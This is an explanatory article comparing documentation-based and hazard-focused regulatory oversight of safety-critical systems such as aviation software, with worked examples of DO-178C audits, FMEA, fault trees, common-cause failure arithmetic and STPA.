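# Documentation-based and hazard-focused oversight of safety-critical systems

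## What a safety regulator checks, and two ways of checking it

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether an airliner, a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform may go into use, and that monitor it afterwards. A single accident in such a system can kill hundreds of people, so the regulator has to judge the system before it does any harm. The company that builds or runs the system does most of the safety work. Its engineers analyse what could go wrong, design protections, test them and write down the results. The regulator must choose how to examine that work. Its inspectors can check that the documents are complete and show that the company followed the rules, or they can concentrate on the few failures that could do the most harm. People who want to oversee the most capable AI models now face much the same choice.

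### Why a regulator cannot check everything

A developer knows its own system far better than any regulator does. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, illustrates this with a test that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires of new jet engines, in which testers fire birds from a cannon into an engine running at high speed. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines this is the front edge of the fan blades, but it varies with the design of the blades and the speed and weight of the bird. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots and argued that faster birds would strain the blades less, but the Airline Pilots Association doubted this. Settling such a question takes engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and this is only one of many tests on one of many systems. Downer concludes that even unlimited money would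 not give FAA staff the hands-on familiarity that these judgements need.

Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, points out that regulators must pay much more than they traditionally have for an inspector who can talk to a company's risk managers as an equal.

A regulator also cannot wait and count accidents, because the worst ones are too rare. American and European guidance for large aircraft uses a figure of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for any failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Rushby (2011) gives one derivation of this figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. At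 10⁻⁹ per hour each, they would together produce about one catastrophe in the life of the whole fleet.

No test programme can confirm a rate that low. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For a tester to be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system must run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is some 300 times the lifetime flying hours of Rushby's imaginary fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to this problem two decades after they first wrote about it. They still found that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it enters service, and that some requirements are well beyond those limits. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but this leaves doubt about whether the test set-up itself is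 right.

The rarity of major accidents also makes it hard to tell whether a regulator's own methods work. Hopkins cites a 2006 report, commissioned by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, on the rules Britain introduced for major onshore hazards in 1999. The report found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of major accidents, and added that such evidence was not to be expected. Regulators therefore need a vocabulary for reasoning about a system's design, since they have to judge the system largely that way.

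### Hazards, failure modes and safety cases

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable conditions. A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or function can go wrong. A hazard can arise without any failure, as when a fire starts in a passenger's suitcase while every part of the aircraft is working. Some failures also cause no harm on their own, such as a dead smoke detector, which hurts nobody until a fire starts. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

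A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, stresses the setting because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous if someone uses it wrongly. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can show that a system is absolutely safe.

Rushby holds that all certification rests on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. His example is fire in an aircraft's cargo hold, for which the details here are invented. The claim might be that a fire in the hold will not stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The argument would be that an automatic system will detect any likely fire early and suppress it until the aircraft lands. The evidence would be trial fires that show how quickly the detectors respond, measurements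 of how long the extinguishing gas stays in the hold, and an analysis of the power supply.

The designer also has to consider how the new system itself can go wrong. Rushby notes that failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, and that loss of function is often the least serious. The suppression system might fail to discharge during a fire, or it might discharge when there is none and cause the crew to look for a place to land. It also adds hazards, such as a pressurised bottle that could burst. Each of these problems needs a further claim, with its own argument and evidence, and may require a design change.

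Kelly complains that real safety cases commonly contain hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives. He bases this on reviewing a number of safety cases and comparing notes with other practitioners, not on a survey. He warns that having a document called "Safety Case" does not mean a company has a safety case.

When a company works to a technical standard, the argument is missing for a different reason. The standard specifies which analyses, tests and records the company must produce as evidence. Its drafters presumably had reasons to think this evidence would make a system safe, but Rushby observes that they generally do not write those reasons down. An inspector can therefore confirm that every required item exists without seeing the argument the items are meant to support.

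In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002) traces the safety case to British nuclear licensing. That system grew out of the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to the first Nuclear Installations Act (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Safety cases came to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, through regulations that the Health and Safety Executive brought into effect in May 1993.

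### An inspector's day under each approach

Documentation-based oversight mainly checks whether required documents exist, are complete and show that the company followed the rules. Hazard-focused oversight ranks the dangers and puts most scrutiny on those that could do the most harm. An inspector would spend a day on an offshore gas platform differently under each approach.

Under documentation-based oversight, the inspector works through a list of required records. The inspector checks whether the emergency plan is current and signed by the right manager, whether the maintenance logs cover every required interval, and whether everyone on the crew list holds a valid training certificate, and records each gap as a finding. Afterwards, the regulator knows how fully the company has kept its paperwork across the whole platform, but may not know whether a particular valve would close.

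Under hazard-focused oversight, the inspector starts with what could destroy the platform, such as a gas leak that meets a spark. The company's analysis lists the controls meant to prevent a leak from causing an explosion. The inspector asks to see a shutdown valve close, times it, and compares that with the time assumed in the analysis. He or she also asks an operator on the night shift what he does when the gas alarm sounds. The inspector leaves many of the other files unread and would miss a fault recorded in one of them.

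Hopkins describes site visits under a mature safety-case regime in much this way. He says inspectors should audit against the safety case, checking that the controls it specifies work as intended, whereas their predecessors checked that hardware worked or that documents were up to date. He suggests that they prepare with a bowtie diagram, which puts a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls on the lines between. Testing whatever equipment an inspector happens to find would not be hazard-focused, because the approach requires choosing what to test by the harm it prevents.

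In practice, regulators mix the two. In its guide *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells Britain's nuclear inspectors to apply the guide's principles in proportion to the radiological hazard. It has a separate guide for inspecting whether a site complies with its licence condition on safety documentation.

### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

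People often confuse this choice with the choice of how to write the rules. A prescriptive rule requires a particular design feature or procedure, while a goal-setting rule requires a safety result and leaves the means to the developer or operator. Wilkinson gives a British example of each. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools unless an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence was needed.

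An inspector could enforce either rule in either way. The rules in the table are real and the inspections are illustrations.

| | Documentation-based oversight | Hazard-focused oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule: test every safety device after setting the tools | The inspector checks that the factory holds a signed test record for each setting of each press. | The inspector picks the presses that could do the worst injury and watches the appointed person test their safety devices. |
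| Goal-setting rule: fence every dangerous part | The inspector checks that the factory has a complete and current written assessment of its dangerous parts and their fences. | The inspector finds the part that could do the worst injury and sees whether a hand can get past the fence. |

The usual labels for safety rules, "prescriptive" and "performance-based", do not help. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, says that professionals use them inconsistently and often with a hint of blame or praise. Some call a rule performance-based when it requires a firm to analyse its risks and run a safety management programme, although such a rule plainly prescribes actions. The chapter sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to an accident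 or the whole problem. It treats enforcement strategy separately.

One regime can contain several kinds of rules. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describes a prescriptive rule from American pipeline regulators, who require operators to protect steel pipe from corrosion with a low electric current. They also cap a pipeline's operating pressure by a formula but let the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. In addition, they require each operator to write a programme for preventing damage from digging, tailored to the land its pipeline crosses.

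Safety-case regimes also contain prescription. Under the British system that Wilkinson describes, the operator in effect writes prescriptive rules for itself. It works out its own controls and procedures, and once the regulator has accepted the case, running the installation in any other way is an offence.

The two choices affect each other. An inspector can easily check whether a company installed a particular valve, but judging a company's own plan for managing its risks takes expertise that, as the National Academies note, an agency may lack. An agency short of experts will therefore tend to pair prescriptive rules with document checks, though it doesn't have to. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules, combined with effective enforcement by factory inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. He believes, as an experienced regulator, that the rules would have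 achieved less without active inspectors, but he doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause.

### What the regulator does with the documents

Hazard-focused oversight also depends on documents. The inspector on the gas platform knew which valve to test, and how fast it had to close, because the company had written a hazard analysis. Wilkinson insists that the operator must do that analysis, since only the operator knows the installation well enough, and that the regulator must challenge it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to identify a site's hazards and the failure modes of its equipment "by a thorough and systematic process". An inspector can hardly judge how thorough that process was unless someone recorded it.

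So the dispute is about how a regulator uses the documents and spends its time. Wilkinson gives the regulator three tasks: judging whether the operator's analysis of its hazards and risks is reasonable, whether the proposed controls can work, and whether they do work in practice on the installation. An inspector can do much of this at a desk, but not the check on whether the controls work in practice. In Wilkinson's experience, some well-run installations submitted poor safety cases, and some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were.

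A regulator can also collect the documents and spend almost no time on them. Hopkins quotes the director of the American offshore regulator, who told the press in 2012 that his agency would do very few audits of the new safety management systems, so that companies would stay engaged in managing their own safety. Hopkins thought a safety-case regime could not succeed under that approach.

### Delegation

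Under delegation, a regulator lets approved employees of the company it regulates make findings on its behalf. The FAA and its predecessors have relied on delegation in some form since Congress first authorised it in the 1920s. In aircraft design, these employees are called Designated Engineering Representatives. They usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and hold senior technical positions on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominates and pays them, and the FAA selects, trains and oversees them. They supervise tests and check calculations and designs against the regulations.

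Rushby grants that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that the representatives know their systems better than an outside reviewer could and that they let the FAA put many more people on the work. Downer argues that a regulator that cannot judge the technology itself has little choice but to judge the people who build it, and that the FAA has quietly come to assess engineers instead of aeroplanes.

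According to the figures he cites, the FAA's two main certification branches had about three designees for each member of staff in 1980 and eleven in 1992. In some sections that dealt with the most complex systems, the ratio exceeded thirty to one.

Delegation could serve hazard-focused oversight well if the regulator's own staff understood the most critical areas, which are often also the newest. The FAA said that designees would handle routine work and free its staff for those areas. But an internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to verify compliance. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of their test plans. Delegation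 was lowest in less innovative fields such as aircraft structures, where the FAA's engineers still knew the technology.

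## How a documentation audit works and why regulators rely on it

Documentation-based oversight is most developed in airborne software, which inspectors judge largely through records of how engineers specified, wrote and tested it. Most of those records follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. A company may in principle use another method. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats the standard as one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European version, accepts an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

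DO-178C sets objectives, which are results the company must demonstrate, and names the records that should contain the evidence. The number of objectives depends on the software's level (a form of development assurance level). A separate safety assessment sets that level based on the worst effect a failure could have. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives the counts in the table. *Explicate ’78*, by NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), explains what most of the levels add.

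| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | Software requirements that trace to the aircraft system's requirements, and tests of the finished code against them |
| C | Major | 62 | Also detailed design requirements, source code that traces to them, and tests that run every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Also tests that take every decision both ways, and more checks by people independent of the developers |
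| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Also tests showing that each condition within a decision can change its outcome |

Level E, for software whose failure would have no safety effect, carries no objectives.

### The audit step by step

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describe an audit in detail. The FAA wrote the procedure for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. A 2017 revision deleted part of it to give reviewers more flexibility, and a 2018 edition covering both versions of the standard replaced the whole document. The 2011 text is still useful because it shows what a reviewer did at each point. It divided the audit into four reviews over the months or years of development, though a project could combine them or need more. FAA staff or the company's own designees could carry out the reviews.

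The first review took place once the company had finished most of its plans. The reviewer's list of required items included five plans (for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance) and the company's standards for requirements, design and code. The FAA expected the company to have reviewed and approved each item and placed it under configuration control, which records every version and change. The reviewer also had to judge whether following the plans would satisfy every applicable objective.

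The second review came when at least half of the requirements, design and code existed, and the third when at least half of the test data did. At these two reviews the auditor relied on traceability, the recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and check it. Imagine an airliner that pumps fuel into a tank in its tail to adjust its balance. The links for one requirement might run like this:

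1. The system requirement is that the aircraft must never become tail-heavy.
2. A high-level software requirement is to close the transfer valve when the tail tank holds 4,000 kg.
3. A low-level requirement is to compare the gauge reading with that limit ten times a second and send the closing command when it reaches the limit.
4. A routine in the source code does this.
5. A test case feeds in readings just below and just above the limit, and a dated log records the results.

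The auditor follows the links downwards and checks that each item exists, agrees with the one above it and belongs to the right version of the software. The auditor also picks a piece of code and looks upwards for the requirement it serves. Designers sometimes add a requirement that comes from no system requirement, such as a limit on how often the valve may move. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement and obliges the company to pass it to the people who assess the whole system's safety. At Level D the links run only from system requirements to high-level requirements to tests, because the detailed design objectives begin at Level C.

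Large programs have too many links for anyone to follow them all, so the FAA made sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. Reviewers selected a representative set of records and used it to judge whether all the work up to that point complied. A reviewer looking for the most dangerous fault would choose records differently, and might spend the whole visit on one component, such as the fuel valve.

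The reviewer sorted any problems into findings and observations. A finding was a failure to show that the software met an objective, while an observation was a possible improvement that the company did not have to make. If the log for the fuel test came from an earlier version of the code, that would be a finding even if the current version worked perfectly, because the company had not shown that it did. The reviewer recorded the name, version and date of every item examined, with enough explanation for someone to reconstruct the reasoning years later. The company could respond to the findings, and the team leader sent it a written report within six weeks.

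The final review came after the company had built and verified the version it intended to fly. The reviewer checked the company's summary of its work, the list identifying the exact software, and the outstanding problem reports. The company had to address all software-related problem reports and action items before the FAA gave approval.

The FAA's involvement varied by project. Its staff had little involvement with Level D software. For the other levels, assessors scored the project on 25 criteria, and a high total could reduce the FAA's involvement. Only five criteria, worth 42 of the 212 available points, concerned the system being built, including its complexity and the novelty of its design. The rest concerned the company's experience, capability and record, and the quality of its designees. This fits Downer's observation that the FAA had come to assess engineers instead of aeroplanes.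 The 2017 revision removed the chapter on involvement to align with the agency's newer risk-based directives, and kept only its worksheets.

### Why software pushed regulators towards evidence about process

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail by running many pumps until they wear out. Software, which does not wear out, fails when circumstances trigger a mistake in its specification or code. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a spare computer running the same program gives no protection against it. Testing can measure software's failure rate directly, but no test programme can run long enough to do this for the most serious failures.

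The time needed depends on the failure rate r that the tester wants to rule out exceeding. For 95 per cent confidence, a failure-free run of T hours must have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening at rate r. That chance is e^(−rT), so the tester needs

T ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Aviation guidance associates major failures with a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, for which 3/r is 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous running. The figure rises to 3,400 years for hazardous failures, at 10⁻⁷, and to about 340,000 years (3 billion hours) for catastrophic failures. Even a thousand copies running side by side would need 340 years to complete the catastrophic case. The testing must also be representative of real use, since a tester learns little from hours of level cruise about code that runs only during an engine fire. If a failure occurs and engineers fix it, they have new software to test.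 Butler and Finelli published this argument in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini.

Regulators stopped asking for a measured failure rate and instead ask the company to break the aircraft down into systems and components, analyse the dangers, and set requirements for each piece of software. They then want evidence that the software meets those requirements. Much of this evidence concerns process, such as who reviewed the design and which version the testers ran.

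Rushby points out a puzzle in this arrangement. The guidance allows different failure rates for different severities, yet the objectives for the higher levels just demand more evidence of correctness. It is not obvious why more of that evidence should mean fewer failures per hour. His answer is that the evidence supports a belief that the software contains no relevant fault at all. Let p be the probability that it is fault-free, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does contain a fault. Then the probability of surviving n flights is

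p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first stays constant. If p is 0.9, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing.

A 0.9 probability that an aircraft type has no faults would still leave about one type in ten with a fault, so flying experience has to supply the rest of the confidence. The test programme before certification might provide a thousand flights, against 100 million or more in the life of a successful type. Rushby argues that regulators in effect need confidence only in the first months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then justify confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet, and so on. This process depends on operators reporting incidents and manufacturers correcting faults quickly, which they generally do in commercial aviation. Rushby's argument is an explanation after the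 fact, and the 0.9 is an illustrative judgement that nobody has measured.

### The safety argument inside DO-178C

A list of objectives does not explain why meeting them should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the explanation by rewriting the standard as an explicit argument. They kept to its wording and avoided guessing at reasons its drafters had not given.

At each level, the argument's conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At Level D, its two main premises are that the high-level software requirements properly carry out the system requirements and that the finished code properly carries out the high-level requirements. These premises show only that the software is correct. Concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into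 the system requirements. Derived requirements must therefore go back to the safety assessors, or the software could acquire behaviour that nobody had examined for danger.

Records of planning, configuration management and quality assurance support confidence in the evidence that a system is safe, but do not themselves make it safe. For example, without version control records, nobody could be sure that a passing test of the software controlling a fuel valve was run on the version installed on the aircraft.

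Many steps in the reconstruction have no stated reason. For Level D, the standard treats the high-level requirements as adequate if they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace to them. Level C also requires them to be verifiable, among other things. Neither the standard nor its supporting guidance explains why the shorter list is enough for Level D but not for Level C. Holloway and Graydon recall that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little about why.

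The missing reasons matter when a company proposes a new method. Level A requires a form of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. If the code closes a valve when the tank is full or the pump has failed, the tests must show that each condition alone can close it. Rushby identifies three purposes this could serve: making testing thorough, forcing engineers to write detailed requirements because they must derive the tests from the requirements and not from the code, and exposing code that no test can reach. A substitute that achieved only thorough testing might look equivalent to an auditor but lose the other two benefits.

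### What the audit does well

A documentation audit is good at detecting omitted work. A requirement with no test or a block of code with no requirement leaves a broken link. Engineers under deadline pressure can easily skip a review, but they will find it harder to fake a convincing dated record of one, with the comments and corrections that a real review generates.

The audit also leaves a record, unlike an inspector's unwritten impression that the engineers seemed competent. After an accident, investigators can use the record to establish which version of the software was flying, which tests it had passed and who approved them. A court can use it to compare what the company did with what it had committed to do.

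Companies can expect broadly similar treatment because the standard gives them all the same list. Rushby credits such standards with setting a solid minimum based on the experience of a whole industry. But Holloway and Graydon cite anecdotal reports from applicants of differences between assessors, and suggest that the standard's unstated reasons contribute to them.

Generalists can do much of the work, which helps an agency that struggles to hire specialists. An auditor who understands software development can check the links for a fuel system one month and an autopilot the next without being an expert in either. Some records still call for expert judgement. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon gives the example of the longest time a piece of software could take to run. Developers must determine this time, but nobody can do so beyond any doubt, so the assessor has to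 decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### What the audit cannot see

In the fuel example, the engineers who set the 4,000 kg limit assumed that the gauge always reads correctly. If the fuel shifted to the back of the tank in a steep climb and made the gauge read low, the software would keep pumping after the tank had passed its limit. An auditor could still examine every record and find all the links complete and all the tests passed. The tests would miss the problem because they feed the software a gauge reading and check its response against the same limit.

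An alert reviewer might still catch a mistake in the requirements. The FAA's planning review covered the applicant's safety assessment, and the review team had to include someone familiar with it. But DO-178C starts from the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon observe that a company that follows the standard with bad requirements may end up implementing those requirements correctly. They also found no objective in the standard that directly requires proof that the software requirements are complete.

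The accident record up to the mid-2010s suggests that the main danger lies in the requirements. Rushby reported in 2017 that investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed requirements. He had earlier concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is thin, since companies do not publish their internal data and outsiders learn details only when something goes wrong. It also cannot separate the effect of DO-178C from that of the companies' long experience, strong safety cultures and extensive flight testing.

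The software level can be wrong in the same way. If the safety assessment wrongly rates a catastrophic failure as minor, the company will develop the software to Level D. The auditor will then check 26 objectives instead of 71, and may find that the company has met them all.

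## How hazard-focused oversight ranks dangers and directs scrutiny

Hazard-focused oversight starts with a judgement about how much harm a failure could do. Engineers rank the ways a system could cause harm and trace how each could come about. The regulator uses the ranking to decide where to send its own staff. The number of objectives that a software auditor later checks also depends on the initial judgement of harm.

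### From a function to a severity class

In aviation, the ranking begins with a functional hazard assessment, which engineers start before they have a detailed design. They list what the aircraft must do, such as steer, hold its cabin pressure or slow down on the ground. Then they identify the ways each function could fail, such as stopping, operating at the wrong moment, or working badly without anyone noticing. For each of these "failure conditions", they describe the effects on the aircraft and the people on board in each phase of flight, and then assign it a severity class.

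Small details can change a hazard's severity class. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson reproduces part of a sample assessment from ARP 4761, an industry guide, for an aircraft that loses its ability to slow down while taxiing. The failure condition is major if the crew do not know about the loss, because the aircraft may roll into the terminal, a vehicle or another aircraft at low speed. It has no safety effect if a warning alerts the crew, because they then steer clear of obstacles and call for a tug.

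The class determines how rare the failure must be. The probabilities in the table come from FAA guidance that Rushby summarised in 2017. The guidance offers them as an aid to engineering judgement. The fourth column shows how often a single failure condition that only just met its limit would occur in Rushby's imaginary fleet of a hundred aircraft, which flies 10 million hours in its life.

| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Expected occurrences in the fleet's life | Development assurance level |
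|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | A |
| Hazardous | Safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew are too overloaded or distressed to do their jobs reliably | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | B |
| Major | Safety margins shrink, or the crew's workload rises, to a lesser but significant degree | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | C |
| Minor | Safety margins shrink slightly | Looser than for major | More than 100 | D |
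| No safety effect | None | No limit | No limit | E |

The regulations also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe. A valve that sticks once in 10¹² hours would fail a thousand times less often than the catastrophic target allows, but it would still break this rule if its sticking alone could bring down the aircraft.

Thresholds like these are partly a social choice. Rushby observes that the public's tolerance of risk does not follow the death toll. He puts typical annual deaths in the United States at 35,000 from road accidents and none from aeroplane crashes. People dread accidents that they cannot control and that kill many people at once, and regulators consider this dread as well as the objective threat.

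Testing cannot show that software meets the strictest of these targets, so the class also sets a development assurance level, such as the DO-178C level for software. This level defines how rigorously engineers must develop the function and the equipment that performs it.

With p again the probability that a system is fault-free, and q the probability that a faulty one fails when called upon, Rushby gives a simplified account of what the extra rigour buys:

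probability of failure on demand = (1 − p) × q.

Early nuclear regulators seemed to assume that every protection system was faulty, which sets p, the probability that a system has no faults, to zero. They therefore required enough random testing to show that q, the probability that a faulty system fails on demand, was below 10⁻³. If they had accepted that careful development made p at least 0.9, they could have reached the same result by testing only to 10⁻², since 0.1 × 10⁻² is 10⁻³. This would have taken about a tenth of the testing.

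Rating a hazard's severity too low relaxes both the probability target and the development assurance level, which is why the rating of one flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX mattered so much.

### Working forward from parts: FMEA

Once engineers know which failure conditions matter most, they have to find out what could cause them. For example, suppose the tail-tank fuel system from the previous section now has two gauges in the tank, and the software closes the transfer valve as soon as either reads 4,000 kg. The failure condition is that the tank overfills and makes the aircraft tail-heavy.

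Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. Engineers list every component, then every way in which each could fail. They trace the effect of each failure on the surrounding equipment and then on the whole aircraft. They rate how severe the effect is, and often how likely it is and how easily someone would notice it. Then they change the design or add checks to deal with the worst entries. Three rows for the fuel system might look like this:

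| Component and failure mode | Effect on the fuel system | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 reads low | Gauge 2 still causes the valve to close | None, though the backup has gone |
| Gauge 1 reads high | The valve closes early | Slightly nose-heavy |
| Transfer valve sticks open | The tank overfills | Tail-heavy and possibly uncontrollable |

The method is good at exposing single points of failure, such as the valve, but it normally considers one failure at a time. The row for a gauge that reads low records no effect on the aircraft, because the other gauge still works, and no row covers both gauges reading low. Analyzing a large system also produces thousands of rows, most of them about trivial failures, and a reviewer can easily confirm that every part has a row without thinking about the few failures that matter.

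### Working back from an accident: fault trees

Engineers start a fault tree by writing an unwanted event at the top, such as "tail tank overfills", and asking what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Engineers break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events whose rates they can estimate from test or service records.

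In the fuel system, the tank overfills if both gauges read low, the valve sticks open, or the software fails to send the closing command. Engineers list the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event, which here is overfilling. The two gauge failures form one combination, while the valve failure and the software failure are each enough on their own. If overfilling is catastrophic, this design breaks the rule against single failures, however unlikely those failures are, and it needs a second, independent way to stop the fuel. To estimate the probability of the top event, engineers multiply the probabilities of independent events under an AND gate and add those under an OR gate when they are small.

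A fault tree handles combinations of failures that an FMEA misses, but it covers only the top events its analysts chose and the causes they thought of. Software and human decisions are hard to include because engineers rarely have a credible failure rate for them. Multiplying the events' probabilities can also give a badly wrong result when the events are not independent.

### When two failures share a cause

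Leave the valve and the software aside, and suppose that each gauge wrongly reads low once in 10⁴ hours, so its failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the gauges fail independently, and someone discovers and repairs any failure within the hour, both fail in the same hour with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both gauges. Ice might block both sensing lines, or a mechanic might calibrate both with the same faulty instrument. This is a common-cause failure. The shared causes alone now disable the pair with probability

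0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The independent failures add only about 10⁻⁸. The pair therefore fails about a hundred times more often than first calculated, although 99 per cent of gauge failures affect only one gauge.

| Design | Probability of losing protection, per hour | Major (10⁻⁵) | Hazardous (10⁻⁷) | Catastrophic (10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 10⁻⁴ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two gauges, 1 per cent of failures shared | 10⁻⁶ | Meets | Fails | Fails |
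| Two gauges, fully independent | 10⁻⁸ | Meets | Meets | Fails |

The severity class determines which of these designs is acceptable. If overfilling were a minor problem, one gauge might be enough. If it were major, the pair with the shared cause would be enough, and engineers could reasonably spend their time elsewhere. If it were hazardous, they would have to find the shared cause and remove most of it.

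A third gauge of the same kind would not help much. Three independent gauges would all fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹², but if 1 per cent of failures still disabled all three, the probability of losing all three would stay at about 10⁻⁶. Engineers do better to use gauges of different designs, with separate power supplies and maintenance. They can overlook links between failures because, as Rushby explains, a component can affect its neighbours in ways unrelated to its function, for example by overheating them or straining their power supply.

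All three designs would pass a completeness check, because each company could supply a functional hazard assessment, an FMEA row for every gauge, a fault tree, test records and the right signatures. A more careful document reviewer would compare the calculated probability with the target and reject a single gauge for a hazardous function. That reviewer might still accept the pair of gauges with a shared cause of failure if the company had assumed independence and reported 10⁻⁸, because the arithmetic would be correct. Finding the mistake requires asking what the gauges have in common.

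Good records still matter to the calculation. Suppose that a gauge stuck at a low reading raises no alarm, and that mechanics check both gauges every 100 hours. By the time of the check, each gauge has about a 1 per cent chance of having failed, so if the gauges fail independently, the chance that both have failed is about 1 in 10,000. Averaged over the 100 hours, that is 10⁻⁶ per hour, as high as the rate from the shared cause. An auditor who noticed that mechanics had skipped the checks would have found a serious weakness.

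### Accidents without a failure: STPA

Analysts use both FMEA and fault trees mainly to look for component failures. Leveson argues that modern systems increasingly have accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. In one of her examples, a US Navy pilot ferrying missiles aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile as a planned test. Nobody involved knew that the software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

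Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control. The analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, computers or organisations, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. In the fuel system, the command to close the valve could be unsafe in four ways:

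- The software does not send it when the tank reaches its limit.
- The software sends it while the aircraft is nose-heavy and still needs fuel in the tail.
- The software sends it too late, after averaging the gauge readings over a minute.
- The software stops sending it before the valve has fully closed.

Next, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. They usually look at the controller's process model, its representation of what the system is doing. The steep climb described in the previous section would make both gauges read low even though neither had failed, so the process model would show room in a tank that had already reached its limit. The analysts turn this scenario into a requirement, for example that the software must stop the transfer whenever the aircraft climbs too steeply for the gauges to be reliable.

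Leveson applies the same reasoning to two landing accidents. The software on an Airbus A320 prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. When one landed at Warsaw, it slid on a film of water and the software did not detect that it was on the ground. The pilots therefore could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, a Tu-204 touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots thought the thrust reversers were deploying and raised engine power to stop sooner, but this drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. In Moscow, the software and the pilots were both wrong about the state of the aircraft, and the two errors together were worse than either alone.

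Analysts can state part of the method formally, including a test that Leveson presents from work by John Thomas. They look for any context in which giving a command and withholding it would both be hazardous, because no controller could act safely there. Reverse thrust passes this test in principle because its hazards arise in different contexts. Deploying it is hazardous in the air, and withholding it is hazardous after landing on a short runway. The software still failed because its sensors could not reliably distinguish these contexts. An inspector who had seen this analysis would want to know how the software determines that the aircraft has landed.

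STPA does not calculate how likely its scenarios are, so it gives a regulator with limited time less help in choosing between them. Leveson, who invented STPA, lists better estimates of likelihood among her research goals. The analysis also depends on the control diagram and will miss any controller or feedback path that the analysts left out. Leveson reports that STPA has outperformed the older methods in every comparison, but that claim needs testing against studies by other people.

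### Choosing which compliance work to check

These analyses rank dangers in the design. A regulator also has to ask where the company is likely to have made a mistake that nobody has caught. The failure of a familiar part may have terrible consequences, but the company may have built that part correctly a hundred times.

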